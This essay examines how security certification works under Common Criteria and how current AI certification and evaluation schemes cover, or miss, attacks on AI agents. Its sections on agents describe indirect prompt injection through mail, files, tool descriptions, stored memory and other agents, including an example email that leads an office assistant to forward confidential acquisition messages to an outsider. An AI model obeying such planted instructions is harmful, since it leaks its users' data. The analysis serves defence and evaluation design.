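# When safety certification of AI systems certifies the wrong attack surface

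## What a security certificate claims and how AI agents are attacked

In security certification, an independent laboratory examines a product against published requirements, and an authority certifies the product if it meets them. Buyers need this because they can rarely inspect what they buy. A ministry that orders ten thousand routers usually has neither the source code nor the staff to look for flaws in them. The main international framework is Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which laboratories apply to operating systems, firewalls, smartcards, payment terminals and many other products. More than thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates, and vendors need one to sell products for use in US national security systems, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026).

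Laboratories and standards bodies have begun to examine AI systems in a similar way. Many of these systems are now agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read outside data and take actions. An agent may read mail, web pages and documents written by strangers, and that text can change what the agent does. A certificate for an agent is worth little if the examination never covered that route. Conventional products have long had this problem, and researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in products with high-grade certificates. Following an evaluation from its first document to its last helps show how this can happen without anyone lying.

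### From protection profile to certificate

Common Criteria (2022) distinguishes between the sufficiency and the correctness of a product's security controls, and an evaluator has to establish both. Controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as described, and correct if they do work as described.

Both judgements need a boundary, and the standard gives the vendor flexibility in drawing it. The target of evaluation, meaning whatever is inside the boundary, may be a whole product, several products together or one component. One of the standard's examples is a database application without the remote client software that normally goes with it. The one condition is that nobody may present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole.

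Many product categories already have a protection profile, a reusable set of threats, assumptions and requirements. *cPP APP SW* (2022), for example, covers application software. For each product, the vendor writes a security target, which sets out what the laboratory will evaluate, against which threats and under which assumptions. The target may follow a profile or be written from scratch. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, describes the security target as the basis on which developer and evaluator agree on the exact scope of the work.

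A security target begins with a security problem, in which each threat is described as a threat agent performing an adverse action on an asset. One of the standard's examples is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who remotely copies confidential files from a company network. The security target then sets out objectives that would together solve the problem. The vendor assigns some of these to the target of evaluation and the rest to its operational environment, which is everything outside the boundary, including other software, the building, the network and the staff. The objectives for the target become functional requirements, which specify what the product must do. Assurance requirements specify the evidence and checks needed to show that it does so.

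Evaluators assume that the operational environment is correct and that the stated assumptions are true, without examining the environment or testing the assumptions. Two of the standard's sample assumptions are that users will not write down their passwords and that the product will not connect to an untrusted network. A third-party component with no available evaluation evidence also becomes part of the environment, with an objective that it works as intended. For example, the security target for an operating system might require the environment to allow access from untrusted networks only through a single file-transfer protocol. The evaluator assumes this condition holds, and the buyer must install and configure a firewall to make it hold.

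Common Criteria also takes the security problem, including the list of threats, as given. The standard does not cover how the vendor defined the problem, even though the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of that definition. Evaluators provide a partial check, because they examine the security target before the product and can object to assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product.

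The vendor hires the laboratory. Once the security target has passed, evaluators examine the design documents, the user guidance, the security of the development process and the product's functions, and then look for exploitable vulnerabilities. According to Patel, who did this work at an accredited American laboratory, evaluators follow the vendor's guides to put the product into its evaluated configuration, the precise settings to which the verdict will apply. They then run the prescribed tests. For example, they might present a device with a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates and watch the network traffic to see whether the device rejects the chain for the right reason. They record evidence for every verdict and submit a technical report to the national scheme, whose reviewers check the work. The security target and a certification report become public, but the technical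 report does not.

### What an assurance level grades

Many certificates carry an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which indicates how thoroughly the product was checked, not how secure it is. Common Criteria (2022) defines the levels as packages of assurance requirements that increase in rigour, scope and depth. At EAL1, the evaluator tests the product against its specification, reads the guidance and searches public sources for potential vulnerabilities, if necessary without the developer's help. EAL2 adds design information and the developer's own test results. At EAL4, the developer must also provide the implementation, such as source code. This is the highest level that, according to the standard, is economically feasible to retrofit to an existing product line. EAL5 requires semi-formal design descriptions, and EAL7 requires formal verification of the design.

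Moving up this scale does not by itself add a security function. The security target sets out what the product must do, and a vendor could in principle take a very small claim to a very high level. Anderson (2008) compared three protection profiles in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. A smartcard profile dealt largely with keeping the chip design confidential, although most attacks on smartcards at the time used probing or power analysis, for which the design was irrelevant. A profile for cash dispensers missed many problems that were already well documented when it was written. A German profile for the cards that doctors and nurses use to log on to hospital systems covered physical tampering, power analysis and abuse of functions in detail, and tied each protection to a purpose. All three specified EAL4+, which is EAL4 with additions. Anderson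 advised ignoring the number at first and asking which protection profile the product had met.

He overstated it slightly, because the levels also set how strong an attacker the product must withstand. Common Criteria measures this as attack potential, the effort an attack needs in terms such as expertise, resources and opportunity. The vulnerability analysis must show that the product resists attackers with basic attack potential at EAL2 and EAL3, "enhanced-basic" potential at EAL4, and moderate potential at EAL5. A higher level therefore means that evaluators looked harder and assumed a more capable attacker, but only within the boundary, threats and configuration fixed by the security target.

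The levels have also lost some importance. The American scheme has replaced them with exact conformance, under which every product in a category meets exactly the requirements of the same protection profile. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, countries recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a collaborative profile developed by an international technical community.

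### What the certificate covers

According to Patel, a certificate means that an accredited laboratory used the standard methodology to examine a specific version of a product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. The formal verdict is just as narrow. It is that the assurance requirements are met, which gives the specified level of assurance that the target of evaluation meets its functional requirements.

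Neither formulation means that the product has no vulnerabilities. The result does not cover the next release or features outside the boundary, even if customers use those features most. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the CC Users Forum, gives the example of a product that goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, at which point the certificate no longer applies to what the vendor ships. The standard also does not assess the inherent strength of cryptographic algorithms, or administrative measures such as staffing rules that have no direct bearing on the product's own security functions.

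Under Common Criteria, the buyer has to check three things: that the security problem in the security target matches their own, that their environment meets the objectives the vendor assigned to it, and that whoever installs and runs the product follows the guidance included in the evaluation. If any of these fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. Public catalogues of certified products make the first check easy to skip, because they often list the commercial product rather than the part the laboratory evaluated.

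After a product goes into use, people will probably find previously unknown errors in it. The standard allows the developer either to correct the product or to change the security target so that the new vulnerabilities fall outside the scope of the evaluation. In both cases the old results may no longer be valid, and keeping the assurance requires a re-evaluation. But a developer who changes the security target can end up with a valid certificate for a product that still has the flaw.

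The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Common Criteria*, tells buyers that the technical assessment is one part of a security review and should not be the only basis for judging risk. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the newest edition of the standard's first part, keeps the earlier warning that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties evaluated and the methods used. Anyone who reads the security target can see these limits, though Patel remarks that buyers rarely check what a boundary leaves out.

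### How an AI agent works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user, though it acknowledges that the term has no settled definition. The Forum distinguishes the language model from the harness, the ordinary software around the model that manages prompts, memory and access to tools.

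An office assistant, for example, might read its user's mail, search the company's files and send messages. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail and point out what needs an answer. The harness combines the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool, any notes saved from earlier sessions and the employee's request into one text, which it gives to the model. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it outputs a tool call, a short structured text request to run the mail-reading function. The harness runs the function, adds the messages to the text and passes everything back to the model. If a message refers to a contract, the model may next request a file search, and the harness adds those results too. The cycle repeats until the model answers the employee instead of making another tool call.

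By then the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of that morning's incoming mail form a single stream. Markers can show where each piece came from, and some developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank those of users and third parties. This training makes the right response likely, but it does not strictly separate instructions from data, so a sentence in a stranger's mail can still influence the model's output much as a sentence from the employee would. Since the output determines the next tool call, that sentence can also affect the company's files and outgoing mail.

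### Direct attacks and indirect prompt injection

In a direct attack, the person using the system tries to make it misbehave through the prompts they type. An employee might try to talk the office assistant into revealing salary files, or into writing a fraudulent invoice, something its developer has trained it to refuse.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party sends the employee an email containing instructions for the assistant, perhaps hidden from human readers by formatting. The instructions tell it to find messages about a pending acquisition and forward them to an outside address. When the employee asks for the usual morning summary, the harness adds the email to the stream, and the model produces a call to search the mailbox and then a call to send a message. The harness runs both because the assistant is permitted to search and send. The employee has done nothing wrong and may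 see only a normal summary. The Frontier Model Forum uses a very similar example.

In the terms of a security target, direct and indirect attacks are different threats. The threat agent in a direct attack is a user with an account, who can watch each response and try again. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim, and the threat agent is someone without an account who may never see the assistant's replies. That person has to write the malicious text in advance, without knowing exactly what the user will ask for. An evaluator can test for direct attacks by typing prompts, but a realistic test for indirect attacks needs working tools, planted content and a legitimate task in progress. A good result on a test for direct attacks is therefore weak evidence about resistance to indirect ones.

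Attackers can also reach the office assistant through channels other than mail. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with a model that has no memory or tools. Such a model takes one input and gives one output, so filters at those two points cover it. The office assistant has at least seven channels besides the employee's own prompt.

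| Channel | What enters the model's text | Who may be able to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Subject lines, message bodies, attachments | Anyone who has the address |
| Web pages | Pages the assistant opens while looking something up | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there |
| Files | Shared documents and search results | Colleagues, clients and suppliers |
| Tool descriptions | The text that explains what a tool does and how to call it | The tool's supplier |
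| Tool outputs | Results, records and error messages | The tool's operator, and anyone whose data it returns |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Anyone whose text influenced those sessions |
| Other agents | Messages and results from agents that share the work | Whoever runs or has compromised those agents |

Some of these channels look less like inputs than others. A tool description looks like documentation, but the model reads it along with everything else, and Chu describes how the operator of a malicious tool server could hide instructions in the descriptions to extract data from an agent. According to the Forum, a compromised tool is doubly dangerous because it can both run harmful code and return text that steers the model. Stored memory can delay an attack's effect. Text from a web page that the assistant opened in March may leave a false note in memory that can shape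 an unrelated task weeks later, when the page is no longer part of the stream.

The attack surface also includes the routes by which an attacker extracts data. The agent can send data out in a message or a web request. If injected text leads the agent to open a web address that the attacker controls, the query in that address can carry confidential data.

### When the attack surface is wrong

Common Criteria defines an attack surface as the set of logical or physical interfaces through which someone may attempt access to a target and its functions. Examples include the casing of a payment terminal and the protocols that a network device accepts. Agents fit this definition too, but a list of interfaces can mislead, because the content that passes through an approved interface needs as much attention as the interface itself. The assistant's mail connection may authenticate correctly, encrypt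 its traffic and reject malformed messages, and so pass every functional test, yet still deliver a well-formed message whose meaning makes it an attack.

An evaluation certifies the wrong attack surface when attackers use a route that it excluded, overlooked or tested too weakly. For example, the office assistant's security target might exclude incoming mail by placing it in the operational environment and assuming that other software removes malicious content before the assistant reads it. The evaluators would accept that assumption, and the certificate's claim would not cover injected mail. A buyer could find this exclusion by reading the security target. An overlooked route is harder to find because the document doesn't mention it. The vendor might list dishonest employees and network eavesdroppers as threat agents, while nobody thinks of the company that writes the tool descriptions.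 Finally, suppose the security target lists indirect prompt injection as a threat and puts mail inside the boundary, but the laboratory tests the assistant with only fifty injection messages copied from published collections. If the assistant resists them all, the laboratory records a pass, yet an attacker could still rewrite another message until it works, using a route that the certificate covers.

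## What current AI certification and evaluation schemes test

The schemes a company can use to vouch for its office assistant cover different things. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines the company itself. The EU AI Act regulates finished systems, with security requirements that depend on what a system is for. AIUC-1, a private scheme, covers one deployed agent, while content-safety tests such as AILuminate grade a model's answers to typed prompts. Some schemes lead to a certificate, while others produce a legal presumption, a report or a score.

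### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, reserves most of its technical requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I), or because it serves a use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, recruitment or the administration of justice. An assistant that summarises mail normally meets neither condition, so Article 15, which covers security, does not apply to it. Article 15 would apply if a company also used the assistant to rank job applicants.

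According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, which reproduces the legal text, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. The fifth paragraph deals with attacks. A system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must also address:

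- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

The list does not include prompt injection, tools or stored memory, but the opening requirement is broad enough to cover them. A stranger who hides instructions in an email is an unauthorised third party trying to alter the assistant's output. A direct attack by an employee fits that description less well, because an employee with an account is an authorised user, but the employee's prompt could still count as an input designed to make the model err. A provider would therefore be unwise to ignore injected mail, although the text does not specifically require testing for it.

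The list also reflects an older line of research. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the typical problem as a model that behaves as expected on test data from the original population but changes its output when the input is perturbed. Much of that research concerns image recognition, where a few altered pixels can change a label. An email containing injected instructions needs no such distortion. The model may read every word correctly, and the attack succeeds because the model follows the instructions. A provider could therefore test thoroughly for perturbed inputs without ever testing for injected instructions.

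Two provisions in the fourth paragraph come close to covering other channels. One requires resilience to errors and faults that arise from interaction with people or other systems, which could include other agents, but it is about malfunction more than attack. The other concerns systems that continue to learn after sale, whose biased outputs may become inputs for later operations. A false note in an agent's memory can also affect later operations, but the agent can reuse the note without the model learning further, so this provision may not apply. The general requirement on third-party attacks is a safer basis for covering false notes.

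Article 15 also sets no minimum level of resilience, number of attack attempts or passing score. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but this requirement does not specifically mention cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but they need not publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. A buyer could learn how accurately the assistant ranks applicants without learning how often a sentence hidden in a CV changes the ranking.

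### Who checks the system, and from when

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the EU AI Act requires its provider to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, providers carry out this assessment themselves for seven of the eight groups of uses in Annex III, including recruitment. This procedure, called internal control, involves no notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess products.

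A provider of biometric systems, the eighth group, may choose internal control only if it has applied the official standards or specifications. If these are missing, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven groups after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

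So the company with the recruitment agent would run its own tests, write its own documentation and declare that the agent conforms. This process is weaker than Common Criteria, under which an outside laboratory does the testing.

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the current dates and made several changes to the procedure. It postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, so no provider has to comply with Article 15 in late 2026. Legislators attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

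Providers of systems already on the market have longer to comply. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as its design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Manufacturers of Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which must now include the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The amendment clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. Where product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so if the standards or specifications they applied also cover all the AI requirements.

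The amendment did not change Article 15, but it mentions agents in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. Generative AI has its own code, while "agentic AI" appears in the last one, a residual code for emerging technologies. The codes determine who may assess an agent but not what the assessor must test. A recruitment agent assessed under internal control would not go to a notified body.

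Under the rules on suppliers, a company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This could help the provider of the recruitment agent find out what a connected tool does. But the duty does not cover tools that a third party releases publicly under a free and open-source licence, and it does not require anyone to test what happens if a tool returns hostile text.

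Authorities can still act after a sale. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can order access to such a system, inspect premises, appoint independent experts and impose fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and report to the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those duties concern the model and its large-scale risks, so they do not replace testing the recruitment agent with its own tools and mail.

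### Routes to a presumption of conformity

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested and has cited in the Official Journal. Providers can also gain a presumption of compliance in two ways under cybersecurity law.

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. EUCC, the first EU cybersecurity certification scheme, builds on Common Criteria, so a security target of the kind described earlier could in time help a system satisfy the Act. The presumption holds only "in so far as" the certificate covers the requirements. If the security target for the recruitment agent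 left the content of CVs to the operational environment, the certificate should give no presumption about instructions hidden in them, but only someone who read the security target would notice this.

The other route is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under Article 12 of that law, a high-risk AI system within its scope is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. In July 2026 the legislators added a matching paragraph to the AI Act. The law firm Hannes Snellman gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which Article 12 applies, nine days after the rules for Annex III.

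Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reads this as giving technical content to "cybersecurity", a term the AI Act had left open. Accuracy and robustness stay under Article 15. The reading is convincing for matters such as access control and security updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply to connected products in general, from routers to toys. They were not written for software that may follow instructions in the text it processes. Much will depend on how strictly authorities read the condition about the declaration. If they accept evidence of ordinary product security, the recruitment agent could comply without anyone having tested it with a hostile CV.

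### The draft standard prEN 18282

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is still drafting prEN 18282, the standard meant to give Article 15 practical detail. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry with a sample of the text, lists 7 May 2026 as the date the draft went out for comment and 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Public comment in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). The catalogue lists the draft as not harmonised, so following it does not yet create a legal presumption of compliance.

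The requirements are not public, because the standards bodies sell the draft and the free sample ends partway through the definitions. The introduction, table of contents and available definitions still show a good deal about the draft's scope.

Unlike Article 15, the draft names prompt injection and defines the direct and indirect forms separately. It lists "documents, web content, or retrieved information" as sources of indirect injection. Its definition of data poisoning also covers data used during inference (the model's normal operation) and retrieval, which may include a corrupted document store and perhaps an agent's saved notes. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation". An injected email generally doesn't fit that definition, so tests for adversarial examples alone would miss it.

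It is harder to tell how much the draft requires against injection. Most of the clause on security measures follows Article 15's list: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the attack, and together they fill about eleven pages. Threats related to generative AI, including large language models, share one heading with no subdivisions. That section begins on page 35, and the clause on testing begins on page 36.

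The testing clause has headings for poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and model-exploitation tests, and for "composite and red-team testing", in which testers act as attackers and may combine methods. Other headings cover test design, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Common Criteria also has to settle these matters, and firm rules on them would be a real improvement on Article 15. No heading mentions tool calls, memory or communication between agents, though the text under the headings might.

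Under the introduction, where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. For systems under internal control, no outside assessor has to review that justification before the system is sold. The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity because other standards cover it. That is sensible for servers and networks, but it is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a mail connector, which is ordinary software that delivers text to a model.

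### ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI EN 304 223

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an organisation's AI management system: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes. The organisation decides which of its activities fall inside the system and explains which of the standard's listed controls apply. A certification body then examines documents and records, interviews staff, and issues a certificate if the audit goes well.

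An auditor might ask the maker of the office assistant how it assesses security risks, who approves a release and what happened after the last failed test. These questions are useful, and a company that can't answer them probably has an insecure product. But the auditor does not have to send the assistant a malicious email, and the standard, whose full text is available only for purchase, sets no attack success rate that the assistant must stay below. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also distinguishes between certifying the management system and examining the agent's behaviour.

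ETSI EN 304 223 deals more directly with the product, setting baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards body, based it on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal. It assigns separate duties to developers, to the organisations that operate a system and to those that control its data.

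The standard presents indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but its requirements are more general. Developers and operators must design a system to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and developers must assess its security before release, preferably with independent testers. If the system connects to other systems or data sources, it should get only the permissions it needs, after a risk assessment.

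For the office assistant, that last requirement might matter more than any filter. An assistant that can read mail but cannot send it to outside addresses has one fewer way to leak the acquisition plans. But the standard does not prescribe specific injection tests or a passing score. It is also voluntary. A company can claim to follow it or have somebody check the claim, but the standard does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

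### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the only scheme here that specifically certifies AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures certified agents, launched it in 2025. Its promoters call it a "SOC 2 for AI agents", referring to the reports that American auditors write on service companies' internal controls. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a third-party listing, counts 49 controls in the January 2026 version, under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

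To obtain a certificate, a vendor must pass both a governance audit and technical tests. An auditing firm accredited by AIUC collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the tests itself and repeats them between the annual audits. *What Is AIUC-1*, by the compliance advisory firm Tevora, stresses that somebody has to attack the agent as well as review policies, and that the results become part of the evidence. This differs substantially from ISO/IEC 42001. The depth varies by subject, and Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy the requirement for some of the safety and society controls.

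Several controls apply to the attacks described earlier. The security controls call for adversarial testing, including prompt injection, and for limits on what the agent can access. The reliability controls require the vendor to restrict unsafe tool calls and have a third party test them. A tester could plant an instruction in the office assistant's mail and see whether the model requests an outgoing message and whether the harness runs the request. This would test for the harmful action itself, whereas a test of the model's wording might detect only a strange sentence in the summary.

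A control on tool calls does not necessarily cover everything a tool returns. An assistant might refuse every unauthorised call in a test where no tool is compromised, yet still obey an instruction in a compromised tool's output. The certificate's coverage of this attack depends on which tools the testers compromised.

AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, and the changes have moved it closer to how agents now work. According to Tevora, recent revisions added requirements on agents' identities and access rights and on two protocols: MCP, which agents use to connect to tools, and A2A, which they use to communicate with each other. AIUC-1 also maps its controls to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of common security risks that includes poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. A mapping is weaker than a test because it shows only that a control relates to a risk,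 not whether anyone tried the attack.

The certificate applies to the agent that the vendor put forward. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and Zeltser points out that the vendor chooses the agent, its tools, its data flows and its deployment setting. He advises buyers to find out exactly which of these the audit covered, and which model versions. AIUC seems to accept the need for this. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it recommended that assurance for important AI uses end in a documented conclusion about the specific deployment.

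AIUC-1 has no legal force, and no external accreditation body backs it. But a buyer worried about prompt injection through email would learn more from a detailed AIUC-1 report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as long as the report covers the same assistant and email connection the buyer would use.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The United States has no federal certificate for AI agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models, works on evaluation methods and publishes some findings as reports. A developer cannot use such a report as proof that a product has passed a federal security standard.

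CAISI does name the relevant attack, indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions, which NIST calls "agent hijacking". After running its own experiments, CAISI concluded, among other things, that evaluations need to be adaptive, because new attacks can expose weaknesses in systems that withstand known ones. The freely available parts of the European texts described above are all less explicit about updating such tests as attacks change.

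In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents and research on agent security and identity. The initiative develops standards, so it does not give buyers a list of certified agents. Its identity work is relevant to messages between agents, because an agent that cannot verify who sent a message has little basis for deciding what the sender may ask of it. Verifying the sender would not ensure that the message is safe, since a correctly identified agent may be passing on instructions from a malicious web page.

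### Two content-safety tests

Testers produce many of the best-known safety scores by sending a model prompts and judging its answers. A prominent example is AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024. It covers twelve hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, self-harm, privacy and unqualified professional advice. The first version used 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half hidden so that developers could not train on them. Several evaluator models check whether each answer breaks the rules for its hazard. The system receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based largely on how it compares with reference models.

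Because the prompts are hidden, a developer cannot get a good grade by memorising the test. But every prompt comes from a simulated user, and each test consists of one prompt and one answer. The tests don't include a mailbox, file search or messages from strangers to the assistant. MLCommons has since added a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards. This benchmark makes the direct attacks harder but still doesn't test indirect ones.

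China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but it matters in practice because Chinese rules require many public-facing services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. It covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. An annex lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of other people's rights.

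The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document on which the standard builds, describes the content tests. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Other questions check that the model refuses the requests it should and does not refuse harmless ones. The results go into the provider's assessment report, and the authorities decide on registration.

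AILuminate and the Chinese tests both examine content, but an agent hijacked by prompt injection can do serious damage without producing any objectionable content. Suppose the office assistant forwards messages about an acquisition to a stranger and gives the employee a polite, accurate summary. A content grader would find nothing wrong with the summary or the forwarded messages, since they contain no hate, violence or political offence. The harm comes from sending the messages to a stranger, and neither test records who receives them.

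### Which channels the schemes cover

The table compares the schemes by the channels through which an attacker can reach an agent. "Required by name" means that a requirement or test explicitly mentions the channel or an attack through it. "General wording" means that a broader requirement reasonably includes the channel, but an assessor could comply without testing it. For ISO/IEC 42001, "not covered" means only that the standard doesn't require an attack test of the channel, since a company may examine any channel in its own risk assessment.

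| Scheme | User prompts | Retrieved content | Tool descriptions and outputs | Memory | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | General wording | General wording | General wording | General wording | General wording |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Attack defined by name; requirements not public | Attack defined by name; requirements not public | Requirements not public | Requirements not public | Requirements not public |
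| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | General wording | General wording; attack named as a risk | General wording | General wording | General wording |
| AIUC-1 | Required by name | General wording on prompt injection | Tool calls and MCP required by name; descriptions and outputs under general wording | General wording | Required by name, through A2A |
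| CAISI | No certification requirements | Attack named in research; no certification requirements | No certification requirements | No certification requirements | No certification requirements |
| AILuminate | Required by name | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| GB/T 45654-2025, content tests | Required by name | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

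## Scopes and assumptions that exclude the real attack

Before a laboratory tests a product, someone decides which attackers to assume and where the product's boundary lies. Either decision can exclude the attack that later matters most, and the certificate will still be accurate. The assumed attacker was the problem for Windows 2000, while the boundary was the problem for Windows NT and the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to guard cryptographic keys. These cases are more than twenty years old, but a vendor could write the same exclusions into a security target for an AI office assistant. In 2026, an AI company gave a similar reason for not fixing a reported flaw.

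### Windows 2000 and the non-hostile user

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, with an added requirement on how Microsoft corrects flaws. According to the American scheme's public record, NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), evaluators at the commercial laboratory SAIC installed the system in five configurations, from a stand-alone workstation to a server that manages a whole network's accounts. They ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on each and wrote further tests for areas the suite covered poorly.

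In a press release, Microsoft (2002) praised the laboratory's "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". Microsoft (2002) went further the same day, introducing an interview with two executives by citing the highest certification for the "broadest set of real world scenarios" that any operating system had achieved.

SAIC evaluated Windows 2000 against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in 1999. The profile is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faces "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It is not meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people, and it only partly addresses malicious developers and administrators.

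Shapiro, who worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, put this into everyday terms in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. Users shouldn't connect the computer to the internet or run email, and they should install software only if they trust its developer completely. Shapiro also gave an example of why buyers should, as Anderson advised, look at the requirements before the level. Suppose a customer needs software that paints the screen black, and a vendor offers a program that very reliably paints it red. An EAL4 certificate would only make the customer more confident that the program paints the screen red. In Shapiro's view, Microsoft had likewise spent millions of dollars to show that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

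Shapiro also criticized EAL4 itself, comparing it to an audit that checks whether the paperwork exists but never whether the numbers are right. According to the article, essentially nobody inspects the code.

A reader of a cryptography mailing list objected that the profile described its environment as "moderate" risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, advised reading "moderate" as "low", because the term became standard before people routinely connected computers to the internet. The same message was less critical of EAL4 than the article was, since it acknowledged that evaluators at that level check the design documents against the profile.

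The official record doesn't fully support Shapiro's reading of the assumed attacker. NIAP describes "a relatively benign environment", meaning that all the information on the system is equally sensitive and all users have clearance for it. It adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to exceed their permissions, so the evaluation did consider some dishonest insiders. However, Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* lists an assumption, A.COOP, that authorised users will act "in a cooperating manner in a benign environment". A buyer who read both documents could reasonably have wondered how much misbehaviour the product had to withstand.

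The evaluation assumed that every machine on the network followed the same security rules under a single management, inside premises with controlled access. Connecting a computer to the internet breaks that assumption immediately, because the computer can then exchange data with millions of machines that its owner doesn't manage. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* lists functions that the evaluation also left out, including email services, web applications and the firewall.

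### The defence of the certificate

*On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) responded to Shapiro's widely circulated article. Shapiro's claim about code was wrong. Evaluators at EAL4 must study a sample of the implementation, and if it raises concerns, they should keep sampling until they are confident in the security functions. But the evaluation methodology at the time required resistance only to attackers with low attack potential, so this requirement, too, left determined professionals outside the test.

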